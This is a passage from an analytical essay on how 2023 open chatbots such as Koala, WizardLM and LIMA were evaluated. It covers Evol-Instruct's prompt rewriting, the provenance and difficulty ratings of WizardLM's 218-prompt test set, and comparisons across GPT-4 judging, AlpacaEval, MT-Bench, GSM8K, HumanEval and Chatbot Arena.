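Koala does look close to the best open models in one other test from May 2023. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, had ChatGPT mark answers to more than 300 questions written by GPT-4. Koala averaged 8.88 out of 10, Vicuna 8.96 and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca 8.60. Their own model got the highest mark among the open models, 9.02. Marks this high leave little room for differences to appear. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 marked Koala a full point below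 Vicuna.

Researchers have since tried to correct such comparisons for style. The correction came too late to be applied to Koala, but *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. In a newer version of AlpacaEval with a much stronger reference model, adjusting for answer length raised Vicuna's win rate from 6.7% to 10.5%. Vicuna still ranked last of the 20 models, as it did in Arena ratings adjusted for style.

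### Did imitation add any knowledge?

Outside tests of Koala itself also support the follow-up study's finding about knowledge. On MMLU, Koala scored 44.7% and untuned LLaMA 47.0%. A results file on Hugging Face shows Koala behind LLaMA on school science questions (52.9 against 56.3) and on choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (77.5 against 80.9). Koala did much better than LLaMA on TruthfulQA (50.1 against 39.9), which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. It may have picked up some of ChatGPT's caution about such claims without learning many new facts.

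Vicuna's results are evidence against the broader conclusion. Like the imitation models, it was trained on ShareGPT data, yet it scored 52.1% on MMLU, 5 points above untuned LLaMA. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The version trained on a selected 4.8 million tokens scored 37.3% on MMLU, and the one trained on all 370 million scored 47.1%, though their MT-Bench scores were almost the same, at 5.95 and 6.00. In the follow-up study, by contrast, more imitation data had not improved MMLU accuracy.

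The difference could come from how the two groups cleaned their data or trained their models, but neither study establishes the cause. The follow-up study shows that one way of imitating ChatGPT added little knowledge, but does not rule out that more ChatGPT conversations could help.

### Which of the April claims held

Koala still led Alpaca on prompts that Koala's developers had not selected, both in the Arena votes from May to November and on MT-Bench. Model size had been a possible explanation for the lead in April, but it can't explain these results because LMSYS used an Alpaca with 13 billion parameters. Koala's lead was in conversation rather than knowledge, since Alpaca did better on MMLU.

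The suggestion that Koala was close to ChatGPT did not hold up. Koala was far behind in the Arena, on MT-Bench and on MMLU, and its developers came to doubt such claims within two months. In their follow-up study, they list Koala among the imitation models that led people to believe open models were rapidly catching up with commercial ones. The developers had little to gain from their later conclusion, and they based it on benchmark questions written by other people, so it deserves more trust than the 70% from their own prompts.

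## WizardLM: 218 prompts balanced by difficulty

WizardLM came out in late April 2023, a few weeks after Koala. Most of its developers worked at Microsoft. They thought chatbots were trained on too few difficult prompts, so they had ChatGPT write harder ones and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. They tested the model mainly on 218 prompts of their own, spread across all levels of difficulty.

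Koala's training and test prompts resembled each other because both included queries that users had posted online. WizardLM's developers say that people wrote its test prompts, while language models generated nearly all of its training prompts. If WizardLM had an advantage on its own test set, the most likely reason is that the training and test prompts reflect the same idea of what makes a prompt difficult.

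### The case for harder prompts

According to the 2023 version of *WizardLM*, people write mostly easy prompts because few annotators are experts and inventing difficult tasks is tiring. The researchers had ChatGPT rate prompts for "difficulty and complexity" from 1 to 10, and most of the ShareGPT and Alpaca prompts scored as easy or moderate.

WizardLM criticizes the Self-Instruct and Vicuna test sets as mostly easy, by its own ratings, and counts only nine skills among Vicuna's 80 prompts. The complaint is reasonable, and LMSYS had made a similar one about the Self-Instruct set. If two chatbots can both answer nearly every prompt, raters are left comparing their style. Harder prompts would help, but only if the ratings identify prompts that really are hard to answer.

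### How Evol-Instruct works

The researchers called their method Evol-Instruct. It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and puts each through four rounds of rewriting. In each round, a program picks one of six operations at random, with equal probability, and has ChatGPT apply it. The examples below are invented and all start from the prompt "How do I grow tomatoes?"

| Operation | What ChatGPT has to do | Possible result |
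|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more requirement | How do I grow tomatoes on a balcony with four hours of sun a day? |
| Deepen | Ask about more aspects, or in more depth | How do I grow tomatoes, and how do soil, watering and pruning affect the harvest? |
| Make concrete | Replace general concepts with specific ones | How do I grow cherry tomatoes in ten-litre pots? |
| Add reasoning steps | Ask explicitly for reasoning in several steps | When should I sow tomatoes to have ripe fruit by August? Work it out step by step. |
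| Complicate the input | Add material such as a table, code or a database | Here is a table of how much I watered six tomato plants and how tall they grew. Which plants got too much water? |
| Invent a rarer prompt | Write a new prompt in the same field on a less common subject | How do I grow wasabi? |

The first five operations are meant to make a prompt "a bit harder to handle" for systems like ChatGPT while keeping it reasonable for people. In most of these operations, ChatGPT may add only 10 to 20 words at a time, so that the prompts don't become extreme too quickly.

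The changes build up over the rounds. If the first three draws are "make concrete", "deepen" and "add constraints", the tomato question could become "How do I grow cherry tomatoes in pots on a balcony with four hours of sun a day, and how do soil, watering and pruning affect the harvest?" If the fourth draw is "invent a rarer prompt", ChatGPT writes a new prompt of similar length and difficulty, perhaps about wasabi. The chance of never drawing that operation in four rounds is (5/6)⁴, or 48%, so about half of the original prompts should lead to at least one entirely new one.

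ChatGPT also answers each new prompt. The researchers discard a rewrite in four cases:

- ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the previous version.
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that ChatGPT could not cope.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite repeats wording from the instructions, such as "given prompt".

When a rewrite fails, the old version goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. None of these checks establishes that a prompt makes sense or its answer is correct. The researchers' illustration of the method includes the question "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" This question has no answer because sound cannot travel through a vacuum, but it would pass the filter if ChatGPT replied with a confident number.

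The process took about 624,000 requests to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 prompts with answers, including Alpaca's original prompts. The researchers trained WizardLM on a random 70,000 of these to match the 70,000 ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. About a fifth of the sample should be original Alpaca prompts. The two training sets match only in the number of examples, since a ShareGPT conversation can contain many exchanges and a WizardLM example has one.

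### Changing accounts of where the test prompts came from

The introduction to the 2023 version of *WizardLM* describes the test set as "manually created", but a later section describes it as real human instructions that the researchers collected from open-source projects, platforms and forums. The April 2023 project page, also titled *WizardLM*, likewise says the researchers collected the prompts.

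The 2024 conference version of *WizardLM* renames the set WizardEval and lists GitHub, ShareGPT, Twitter, Reddit and Discord as its sources. It also keeps the phrase "manually created". Both descriptions could be accurate if the researchers collected a larger pool of prompts, then selected some and perhaps edited them to balance skills and difficulty.

If some test prompts came from ShareGPT, they may resemble Vicuna's training data or even appear in it, which would give Vicuna an advantage in the comparison. Neither version describes a filter like Koala's for removing test prompts that are too similar to training examples.

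### Signs of evolved prompts in the test file

A copy of the test set on Hugging Face, *WizardLM testset.jsonl*, gives a skill and a difficulty rating for each prompt. The observations below come from reading the first 196 prompts, and reading alone cannot establish who wrote any of them.

Some prompts look like things people posted online. In several, a programmer describes a problem at length and pastes in the code that isn't working. One mentions a "popular ~9-year-old SO question" (SO is Stack Overflow, a programming forum). Two entries under "Toxicity" look like social media posts and don't ask for anything. In one, the writer looks forward to getting her tubes tied, and in the other, the writer explains why Donald Trump lost in 2020.

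Many other prompts read like products of Evol-Instruct. One under "Sport" begins "What are the benefits and risks of high-intensity interval training (HIIT) for athletes?" The rest of the prompt is a request for a comparison with jogging, cycling and swimming, then for sample workouts with an explanation of how they help. One would expect a short question to look like this after a round or two of deepening. The two added sentences have 16 and 15 words, each within the allowance for a single rewrite. But teachers also write exam questions like this, so the prompt may not have come from Evol-Instruct.

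Some prompts share wording or structure, which is harder to explain if they came from scattered forum users. Seven prompts ask about the significance of something in a famous work, such as the green light in *The Great Gatsby* or the melting clocks in a Dalí painting, and then ask for evidence from it. Eight multiple-choice questions end with "Choose the correct answer." Three writing prompts introduce the question with "One question that comes to mind is". Two questions about the job market are identical except that one is about artificial intelligence and the other is about 5G.

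Five prompts are labeled with the skill "TruthfulQA", the name of a benchmark of popular misconceptions. At least one looks like an expanded benchmark question. The original question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The test set version begins with the statements that the seeds are nutritious and that many people spit them out, followed by questions about the effects of eating them regularly and how to make them crunchy.

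Some of the reasoning puzzles have no solution. In one, six people sit at a round table, and five each name the two neighbours they want. Their wishes form a closed ring of five, which leaves no seat for the sixth, Frank. In another, a farmer wants 100 animals that produce at least 100 eggs and 100 kilograms of wool a day. Only the chickens lay eggs, one a day each, so all 100 animals would have to be chickens, leaving no wool. A language model that adds conditions without checking them could easily produce puzzles like these, although people make such mistakes too.

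Two prompts end in stray digits, as if someone had copied them from a footnoted text or a chatbot that cites its sources.

The test set also overlaps with the instructions for generating the training data. For the "complicate the input" operation, the researchers gave ChatGPT worked examples, one of which shows a database table and asks for a query that returns the last record in each group. A test prompt asks how to do the same thing in SQL, the standard language for database queries. This is a common programming question, so the overlap may be a coincidence, but ChatGPT was given the example when it wrote training prompts and may well have written similar ones.

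The test set therefore seems to mix real posts with prompts written by a chatbot, or by people following a template. Even if a chatbot wrote most of the prompts that aren't real posts, the researchers may not have used Evol-Instruct. They could have asked ChatGPT for questions on each skill, or found generated questions online. In any of these cases, "real-world human instructions" would be a misleading description of the whole set.

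### What makes a prompt difficult

The researchers describe only one way of rating difficulty on this scale, which is to ask ChatGPT to give a score from 1 to 10 and no reasons. They very likely rated the test prompts this way too. The 2024 version of *WizardLM* compares ChatGPT's average ratings of the training prompts with those of GPT-4 and five human annotators.

| Prompts | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | People |
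|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.00 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
| ShareGPT | 4.63 | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Evol-Instruct, round 1 | 5.48 | 4.68 | 5.51 |
| Evol-Instruct, round 2 | 6.35 | 4.90 | 5.86 |
| Evol-Instruct, round 3 | 6.84 | 5.37 | 6.49 |
| Evol-Instruct, round 4 | 7.08 | 5.54 | 6.82 |

All three rated the prompts harder with each round, though GPT-4's ratings rose less than the others'. Most of the increase in ChatGPT's ratings came in the first round.

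In the test file, 76 of the first 196 prompts are rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, 63 are rated 5 to 7, and 57 are rated 8 to 10. This is fairly balanced, as the researchers intended, and the average is 5.5. An even mix of Alpaca's prompts and the four evolved rounds, which is roughly what WizardLM trained on, would average about 5.8. The test set is therefore closer in difficulty to WizardLM's training data than to the ShareGPT data used to train Vicuna.

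Individual difficulty ratings are less dependable than the averages. The file contains the same programming task twice, rated 6 in one place and 5 in the other. The question "Should I put user's passwords into my database as plain text?" can be answered correctly with a simple no, but it is rated 10, the same as a request for help writing an operating system from scratch.

The ratings also seem to depend heavily on how much a prompt asks for. A question about the two main stages of photosynthesis and the role of chlorophyll is rated 6. A longer one that also asks for the reactants, the products and examples of how plants adapt is rated 8. Among the eight prompts about alternative histories and other hypothetical worlds, the only one with a single question has the lowest rating.

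More than half of the 57 prompts rated 8 or above call for an explanation or essay in several parts. Only 11 are labeled as mathematics, reasoning, code generation, debugging or "complex format", a label that mostly means pasted code. The one reasoning prompt asks what the main types of reasoning are. The three mathematics prompts ask for solutions to famous conjectures, two of which were unsolved in 2023 and one of which had taken mathematicians decades to prove. No chatbot was going to produce a proof, so raters could only judge which response described the problem better.

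Balancing the test by difficulty is the most likely source of an advantage for WizardLM. Evol-Instruct mostly makes prompts harder by adding demands, and ChatGPT gives prompts with more demands higher difficulty ratings. The test has many more of these highly rated prompts than usual. WizardLM was trained on tens of thousands of prompts with several parts, along with ChatGPT answers that dealt with each part in turn. Vicuna's training data included such prompts only as often as ShareGPT users happened to write them.

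In the 2024 version, the researchers defend the ratings by pointing out that they used them only to analyse the prompts afterwards, not to guide data generation or training. They also asked ChatGPT and five annotators which prompt was harder in each of 300 pairs. Agreement between ChatGPT and the annotators' majority was 0.66, about the same as the 0.68 among the annotators, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

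This counters the charge that they fitted the training data to the ratings, and it shows that people and ChatGPT rate similar prompts as difficult. The resemblance remains, though, because the rewriting instructions call for the same kind of difficulty whether or not anyone checks the scores. A prompt that looks difficult also isn't necessarily hard to answer well. A 7-billion-parameter model may be better at writing a decent overview of exercise methods than at solving a short equation.

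### The human study of the 7B model

Ten annotators, whom the researchers describe as well educated, compared the answers of Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and ChatGPT to each prompt. They saw the answers in random order, without the models' names, and ranked them on a scale from 1 to 5 for relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy, with equal ranks allowed. The researchers turned these rankings into wins, losses and ties for each pair of models.

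In the table, the share of ties is whatever the wins and losses leave over.

| Rival and prompts | WizardLM preferred | Rival preferred | Tie | WizardLM's score, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all 218 | 41.3% | 28.9% | 29.8% | 56.2% |
| ChatGPT, all 218 | 28.0% | 40.8% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| ChatGPT, difficulty 8 to 10 | 42.9% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 54.0% |

WizardLM's comparison with Vicuna is better controlled than Koala's comparison with Alpaca. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained on the same number of examples, so neither model size nor the number of examples can explain WizardLM's lead of 12.4 points. The choice of prompts may explain much of it, since the lead shrank to 3.8 points on Vicuna's own 80 prompts. The researchers concluded in the abstract that evolved instructions are "superior to human-created ones", which is a strong conclusion when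 the size of the lead depends so much on the test set.

WizardLM's win over ChatGPT on hard prompts attracted more attention. The result is strange because WizardLM is a small model that learned from ChatGPT's answers, so one would expect it to come closest to ChatGPT on easy prompts and fall behind on hard ones. If around 30% of the prompts count as hard, as in the first 196, the overall figures imply that WizardLM lost on the easier ones, where annotators preferred ChatGPT about 43% of the time and WizardLM about 22%.

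WizardLM may have looked better on hard prompts because a smaller share of them were in its weakest subjects. Among the first 196 prompts, mathematics, reasoning and code (including the "complex format" prompts) make up 44% of those rated below 8, but only 19% of those rated 8 or more. GPT-4's scores, discussed below, suggest that these were WizardLM's weakest subjects. The researchers could have tested this explanation by comparing easy and hard prompts within the same subject.

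Next to the result on the project page, the developers noted that WizardLM still lagged behind ChatGPT on the whole test set, and they called the model's condition "a baby state". The abstract of the 2023 paper mentions that WizardLM was preferred to ChatGPT on complex prompts and says only that it lags "in some aspects". The 2024 version reports on a 13-billion-parameter model, and its abstract claims wins only over baselines such as Alpaca and Vicuna.

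### GPT-4's lower opinion

The researchers also used the Vicuna procedure, in which GPT-4 gives each of two answers a mark out of ten. WizardLM's answer came first for odd-numbered prompts and second for even-numbered ones, which should roughly cancel out any preference for the first answer over the whole set. But GPT-4 scored each pair in only one order, so the researchers could not tell which verdicts would have changed with the answers swapped.

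GPT-4 rated WizardLM 5.8% ahead of Vicuna on the 218 prompts but about level with it on Vicuna's prompts. Human judges also gave WizardLM a much smaller lead on Vicuna's prompts. GPT-4 rated WizardLM 6.2% ahead of Alpaca overall, but the lead came from the easy and hard prompts, not the medium ones.

WizardLM averaged 78% of ChatGPT's score. The researchers emphasize that it reached about 90% or more on 17 of the 29 skills. If the 78% is an average over skills, the other 12 must average around 60% or less. WizardLM did worst on code, mathematics and reasoning. The scores for individual skills are rough, because many skills have only five or six prompts.

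On the hard prompts, GPT-4 gave WizardLM almost 88% of ChatGPT's total score, whereas the annotators rated WizardLM above ChatGPT. But 88% is still well above WizardLM's overall figure of 78%. According to both GPT-4 and the annotators, WizardLM did better against ChatGPT on the hard prompts than on the whole set, which fits the explanation by subject.

Both results can be true, because one counts the prompts each model won and the other adds up their marks. If WizardLM won four of ten hard prompts by 9 marks to 8, tied three at 9 marks each and lost three by 4 to 9, it would have won more prompts than it lost, but its total would be 75 marks to ChatGPT's 86, or 87%. A model that writes slightly better essays and fails badly at programs would get results like these. A count of how many hard prompts each model won in GPT-4's marking would show whether the judges really disagreed.

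### Formatting and working code

The researchers treat the results as a real disagreement and offer two reasons for it. One is that people prefer "tidy and vivid formatting". The other is that annotators gave extra credit for code that compiled and correct mathematics when the answers were otherwise similar in quality.

The first reason is plausible, but it undermines the human result. Formatting was not among the five things the annotators were asked to judge, and the Koala group's follow-up study soon showed how easily crowd workers mistake good presentation for accuracy. If WizardLM won on the hard prompts because of its tidy formatting, the result is evidence that it presents its answers well, which is a much weaker claim than that it handles complex instructions better than ChatGPT. The formatting explanation also leaves unclear why WizardLM would format its answers better than ChatGPT,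 since it learned its formatting from ChatGPT. Possibly ChatGPT's answers to elaborate prompts are more structured than its usual ones, and WizardLM learned to write that way all the time.

The second reason is harder to accept. Extra credit for working code would help WizardLM only if its code worked more often than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's marks suggest the opposite. The hard section also had few coding prompts. One of them, rated 10, asks for a simple version control system (a program that tracks changes to files) in C++. WizardLM, Vicuna and ChatGPT all wrote code for it, while Alpaca replied that it could not write code and listed ten general steps. To reward working code, an annotator would have had to compile and run three programs.

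## WizardLM's scores on its own test set and on others

For the 2024 conference version of *WizardLM*, the developers trained a model with 13 billion parameters and tested it on their 218 prompts and on eight benchmarks by other groups. WizardLM's lead over Alpaca and Vicuna on the 218 prompts also appeared on the other benchmarks. But a variant that almost matched ChatGPT on the 218 prompts was far behind it in mathematics and coding.

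### Five tests of the same models

The table gives five of the nine results published in 2024. The first column gives the score on the 218 prompts as a percentage of ChatGPT's, and the last two give the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Own test set | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 100 | 89.37 | 7.94 | 80.8 | 48.1 |
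| Alpaca-13B | 76.6 | 33.25 | 4.78 | 8.35 | 9.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.9 | 70.43 | 6.21 | 24.34 | 12.5 |
| WizardLM-13B | 89.1 | 75.31 | 6.35 | 37.15 | 24.0 |
| WizardLM-13B, ShareGPT seed | 99.3 | 86.32 | 6.76 | 31.46 | 25.0 |
| WizardLM-70B | 99.7 | 89.32 | 7.46 | 70.61 | 42.1 |

For the "ShareGPT seed" model, the developers applied Evol-Instruct to 70,000 ShareGPT prompts instead of Alpaca's. WizardLM-70B is based on Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA.

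WizardLM-13B beat Alpaca on all nine tests and Vicuna on eight. Vicuna beat WizardLM only on TruthfulQA, by 52.7 to 50.6. The developers also report an average over the nine tests. Including their own 218 prompts in it reduces WizardLM's lead over Vicuna from 4.6 points to 4.4.

The comparison with Alpaca is the best evidence for Evol-Instruct. The developers retrained Alpaca from the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, with 70,000 examples and ChatGPT's answers, so the main difference was that WizardLM's prompts had been rewritten. Part of WizardLM's lead on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher. But length can't explain why WizardLM solved more than four times as many mathematics problems as Alpaca. On the HumanEval coding test, WizardLM scored above the 15.8% that the *WizardLM* project page gives for untuned LLaMA-13B, while Alpaca and Vicuna scored below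 it.

### How Alpaca reached 76.6%

Alpaca solved about a tenth as many GSM8K problems as ChatGPT, but it earned 76.6% of ChatGPT's marks on the 218 prompts. One reason is that the judge gives marks for fluent, relevant text even when the answer is poor. If ChatGPT averaged 9 out of 10, Alpaca averaged 6.9.

If GPT-4 gives a weak but readable answer 6 marks and an excellent one 9, a model that gives only weak answers scores 67%, and every better model scores between 67% and 100%. The lowest score in the 2024 study was 58.4%, for a LLaMA model trained on academic language tasks. GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to text-davinci-003's on only 14% of AlpacaEval prompts.

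This makes 89.1% sound closer to ChatGPT than it is. One way to correct for the compression is to measure how much of the gap between Alpaca and ChatGPT each model closed. On the 218 prompts, that gap is 23.4 points. WizardLM-13B scored 12.5 points above Alpaca, so it closed 12.5/23.4, or 53%, of the gap. The table applies the same calculation to the other tests.

| Share of the distance from Alpaca to ChatGPT | Own test set | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval |
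|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 44% | 66% | 45% | 22% | 8% |
| WizardLM-13B | 53% | 75% | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| WizardLM-13B, ShareGPT seed | 97% | 95% | 63% | 32% | 41% |
| WizardLM-70B | 99% | 100% | 85% | 86% | 85% |

By this measure, WizardLM-13B was about halfway from Alpaca to ChatGPT on both its own prompts and MT-Bench. It led Vicuna by about 9 points on both its own prompts and AlpacaEval, so these scores show no added advantage over Vicuna on WizardLM's prompts. In the human study of the 7-billion-parameter models, however, WizardLM's lead was much smaller on Vicuna's prompts than on its own.

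### A 13B model at 99.3%

The ShareGPT-seeded model, by contrast, closed 97% of the gap to ChatGPT on the developers' prompts but 32% on GSM8K and 41% on HumanEval. It solved 31% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with ChatGPT's 81%, and 25% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with ChatGPT's 48%.

This model and WizardLM-70B also score only 0.4 points apart on the 218 prompts, though they are 39 points apart on GSM8K. Once both models answer most prompts well, a judge comparing fluent answers has little reason to mark either down. AlpacaEval, where they are 3 points apart, has the same problem.

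Mathematics and code made up a minority of the 218 prompts in the test set and had little effect on the overall score. For example, Tulu-13B, another open model in the 2024 study, nearly equalled WizardLM-13B on GSM8K (36.5) and came close on HumanEval (21.3), but it scored only 79.8% on the test set, 3 points above Alpaca. A user who wanted help with calculations would have learned very little from the score on the developers' set.

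### What the ShareGPT seed changed

Replacing Alpaca's prompts with ShareGPT's as the starting material raised the score on the developers' prompts from 89.1 to 99.3. The gain looks suspicious because the developers name ShareGPT as one source of the test prompts, so the new training data could contain some of those prompts or close variants of them.

But the AlpacaEval score rose by 11.0 points, slightly more than the 10.2 on the developers' set. The increase on the developers' set is therefore not enough to show that WizardLM has an advantage on its developers' own prompts. The new training data may have produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher on many kinds of prompt.

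AlpacaEval is not completely separate from ShareGPT either, since 156 of its 805 prompts come from Koala's test set, which very likely includes ShareGPT queries. The Koala prompts could explain only part of the 11-point increase. To produce all of it, the win rate on them would have had to rise by 57 points, and a model that already wins about 75% of comparisons can gain only about 25.

Comparing models with similar AlpacaEval scores gives a rough idea of how much of the increase was specific to the 218 prompts. The 2024 study includes a WizardLM based on Mistral-7B, which scored 80.7 on AlpacaEval and 91.3 on the developers' set, and one based on LLaMA-65B, which scored 87.5 and 97.5. On a straight line between these two, the ShareGPT version's AlpacaEval score of 86.3 corresponds to about 96.4 on the developers' set. That version actually scored 99.3, so perhaps 3 of the 10 points came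 from prompts that suited the new training data. Those 3 points could also be chance, because the set has only 218 prompts and the line is based on only two models.

WizardLM's score on GSM8K fell by almost 6 points with the new seed, so the change that brought the model level with ChatGPT on the 218 prompts left it further behind in arithmetic. To find out why, the developers had ChatGPT classify 2,000 prompts from each source. It labelled 11.8% of Alpaca's prompts as mathematics but only 4.3% of ShareGPT's. The smaller share of mathematics prompts is a plausible explanation for the drop, although the developers did not test it by adding such prompts back.

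### Other judges and follow-up questions

The developers ran much of this evaluation themselves, but outsiders also published figures for the first WizardLM-13B. *AlpacaEval*'s 2023 documentation lists the model at 75.3% and Vicuna at 70.4%, which matches the 2024 study. It lists ChatGPT at 86.1%, about 3 points lower than the study does. The ShareGPT-seeded model would have equalled ChatGPT by that figure.

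The documentation also shows what happens with a different judge. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.7 points.

| Judge | WizardLM-13B | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 70.4% | 86.1% |
| Claude | 66.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 64.1% | 66.1% |

WizardLM is ahead of Vicuna in every row, but its lead reaches about two standard errors only when GPT-4 is the judge. All three models score close together under the other judges. The documentation reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 69% of the time, Claude 66% and ChatGPT 60%. GPT-4 is the most reliable judge by this measure, so its result deserves the most weight, though part of the 5-point lead may reflect GPT-4's biases.

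In June 2023, LMSYS published results that reversed the order of the two models, with Vicuna-13B scoring 6.39 on MT-Bench and WizardLM-13B 6.35. The 2024 study gives the same score for WizardLM but 6.21 for Vicuna, probably because the study tested Vicuna version 1.1 and LMSYS tested the newly released version 1.3. WizardLM led Alpaca in both sets of results.

The scores for opening and follow-up questions show where WizardLM lost ground.

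| MT-Bench, June 2023 | Opening question | Follow-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | 7.12 | 5.59 | −1.53 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.81 | 5.96 | −0.85 |
| WizardLM-30B | 7.13 | 6.89 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT | 8.08 | 7.81 | −0.26 |

WizardLM-13B beat Vicuna on opening questions but lost on follow-ups, which fits the fact that only Vicuna was trained on whole conversations. The 218 prompts in WizardLM's own test set include no follow-ups, so they tested the model only on opening questions, where it did better.

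On opening questions alone, WizardLM-13B earned 88% of ChatGPT's score, almost the same as its 89.1% on the developers' prompts. This is further evidence that the choice of prompts did not inflate the 89.1%, even if that figure overstates how close the model was to ChatGPT in conversation.

WizardLM-30B's results are less consistent across tests. The project page reports that it reaches 97.8% of ChatGPT's performance on the 218 prompts, almost 9 points more than the 13B model. On MT-Bench's 80 opening questions, the two models score about the same. The 30B model does better on MT-Bench's follow-up questions, which the developers' test doesn't have, and on HumanEval, where it scored 37.8%. Either the 218 prompts measure something that the opening questions do not, or one of these two small tests gave an unusual result.

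### What Arena visitors preferred

Chatbot Arena ratings translate into expected results. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then A's expected score, with ties counted as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In June 2023, WizardLM-13B had 1048 points and ChatGPT had 1130. The 82-point difference gives WizardLM an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.205), or 38%, against ChatGPT. Its expected score is 66% against Alpaca, which had 930 points, and 48% against Vicuna, which had 1061, so visitors liked WizardLM and Vicuna about equally.

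The tie with Vicuna persisted as both projects released new versions. Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230905* (2023), a copy of the LMSYS table, lists the 13-billion-parameter versions of WizardLM and Vicuna at 1046 points each, although WizardLM scored 7.20 on MT-Bench and Vicuna 6.57. In December 2023, LMSYS gave WizardLM-70B 1096 points and Vicuna-33B 1093, even though WizardLM-70B is twice the size and scored 0.6 points higher on MT-Bench.

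Vicuna may also have had an advantage in the Arena. It was trained on conversations shared by people who tried out chatbots, and Arena visitors are probably similar people with similar requests. Arena conversations can also continue past the first answer, which suits Vicuna's training. The ratings therefore don't prove that Evol-Instruct was no better than ShareGPT data, but they don't support the claim that evolved prompts are superior.

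### Release notes and the score above 100%

The developers kept reporting scores on the 218 prompts when they announced new models. On 25 July 2023 they released a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and WizardLM Team's *WizardLM 13B V1.2* gives its score as 101.4% of ChatGPT's. The team described the model's MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results there as a "self-test" and said it would request a review.

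The table compares the developers' claims with LMSYS's results. The developers' figures are those listed in July and August 2023, and the last column is calculated from Arena ratings.

| Version | Share of ChatGPT's score, 218 prompts | MT-Bench, developers | MT-Bench, LMSYS | Expected Arena score against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B V1.0 | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| 13B V1.0 | 89.1% | 6.35 | 6.35 (June 2023) | 38% (June 2023) |
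| 30B V1.0 | 97.8% | 7.01 | 7.01 (June 2023) | – |
| 13B V1.1 | 99.3% | 6.76 | 6.76 (Sept. 2023) | – |
| 13B V1.2 | 101.4% | 7.06 | 7.20 (Sept. 2023) | 40% (Sept. 2023) |
| 70B V1.0 | – | 7.78 | 7.71 (Sept. 2023) | 48% (Dec. 2023) |

Version 1.1 is almost certainly the ShareGPT-seeded model from the 2024 study, because the two have identical scores on all four tests listed for both. The developers' MT-Bench figures match LMSYS's or differ by at most 0.14 points, and for version 1.2 LMSYS's figure is higher. Careless testing is therefore unlikely to explain the problem with the 101.4% figure.

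A score of 101.4% means that GPT-4 gave WizardLM slightly more marks in total than it gave ChatGPT. If ChatGPT averaged 8.5, WizardLM averaged about 8.6. The score fairly describes GPT-4's marks on these prompts but is a poor guide to how WizardLM performs in other uses. Version 1.2 solved 55.3% of GSM8K problems, against ChatGPT's 80.8%, and its September Arena rating implies that it would lose to ChatGPT more often than it won. Between versions 1.0 and 1.2, the score on the developers' prompts rose by 12 points, while the expected Arena score rose by about 2. Some of the difference between those gains may be noise, because the mix of models and voters in the Arena changed over the summer.

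The 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to ChatGPT. The developers released it on 9 August 2023, and their page, *WizardLM 70B V1.0* (2023), lists scores of 92.9% on AlpacaEval, 77.6% on GSM8K and 50.6% on HumanEval. These scores are higher than the 70B results in the 2024 study, which probably come from a different training run. The released model scored higher than ChatGPT did in that study on AlpacaEval and HumanEval, and about 3 points lower on GSM8K.

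In the Arena, WizardLM's 70B model was 16 points behind the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by December, after 5,865 votes. By then, LMSYS had replaced its original Elo calculation, which gives recent votes more weight, with a Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once and gives steadier ratings. The Arena votes are consistent with the developers' claim of near parity for the 70B model, but not for the 13B one. Models of both sizes had scored around 100% on the 218 prompts.

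ChatGPT was also improving, so a percentage of its score means little without the version and date. In the February 2024 edition of the LMSYS table, which gblazex reproduced in *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*, the 7.94 on MT-Bench belongs to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the June version has 8.39. WizardLM-70B was therefore 0.2 points behind the March version and 0.7 behind the June version.

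The summary table in the 70B release notes dropped the column for the 218 prompts and included GSM8K instead. Microsoft AI's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes an MT-Bench evaluation of the later WizardLM-2 series. The group also built a new offline test set, WizardArena, specifically to predict Arena ratings. According to *Arena Learning* (2024), WizardArena's predictions closely match the real ratings. The developers never reported checking the 218 prompts against Arena ratings.

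## LIMA: 300 prompts, most of them written by the authors

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", appeared in May 2023, a few weeks after WizardLM. Most of its 15 authors worked at Meta. LIMA trained on 1,000 examples with answers written by people, while Koala and WizardLM had trained on tens or hundreds of thousands, many with answers from ChatGPT.

The authors also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. To keep these separate from the training data, they split into two groups, one writing prompts for training and the other for testing.

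### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

*LIMA* was meant to test the researchers' Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment only teaches the model which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong pretrained model.

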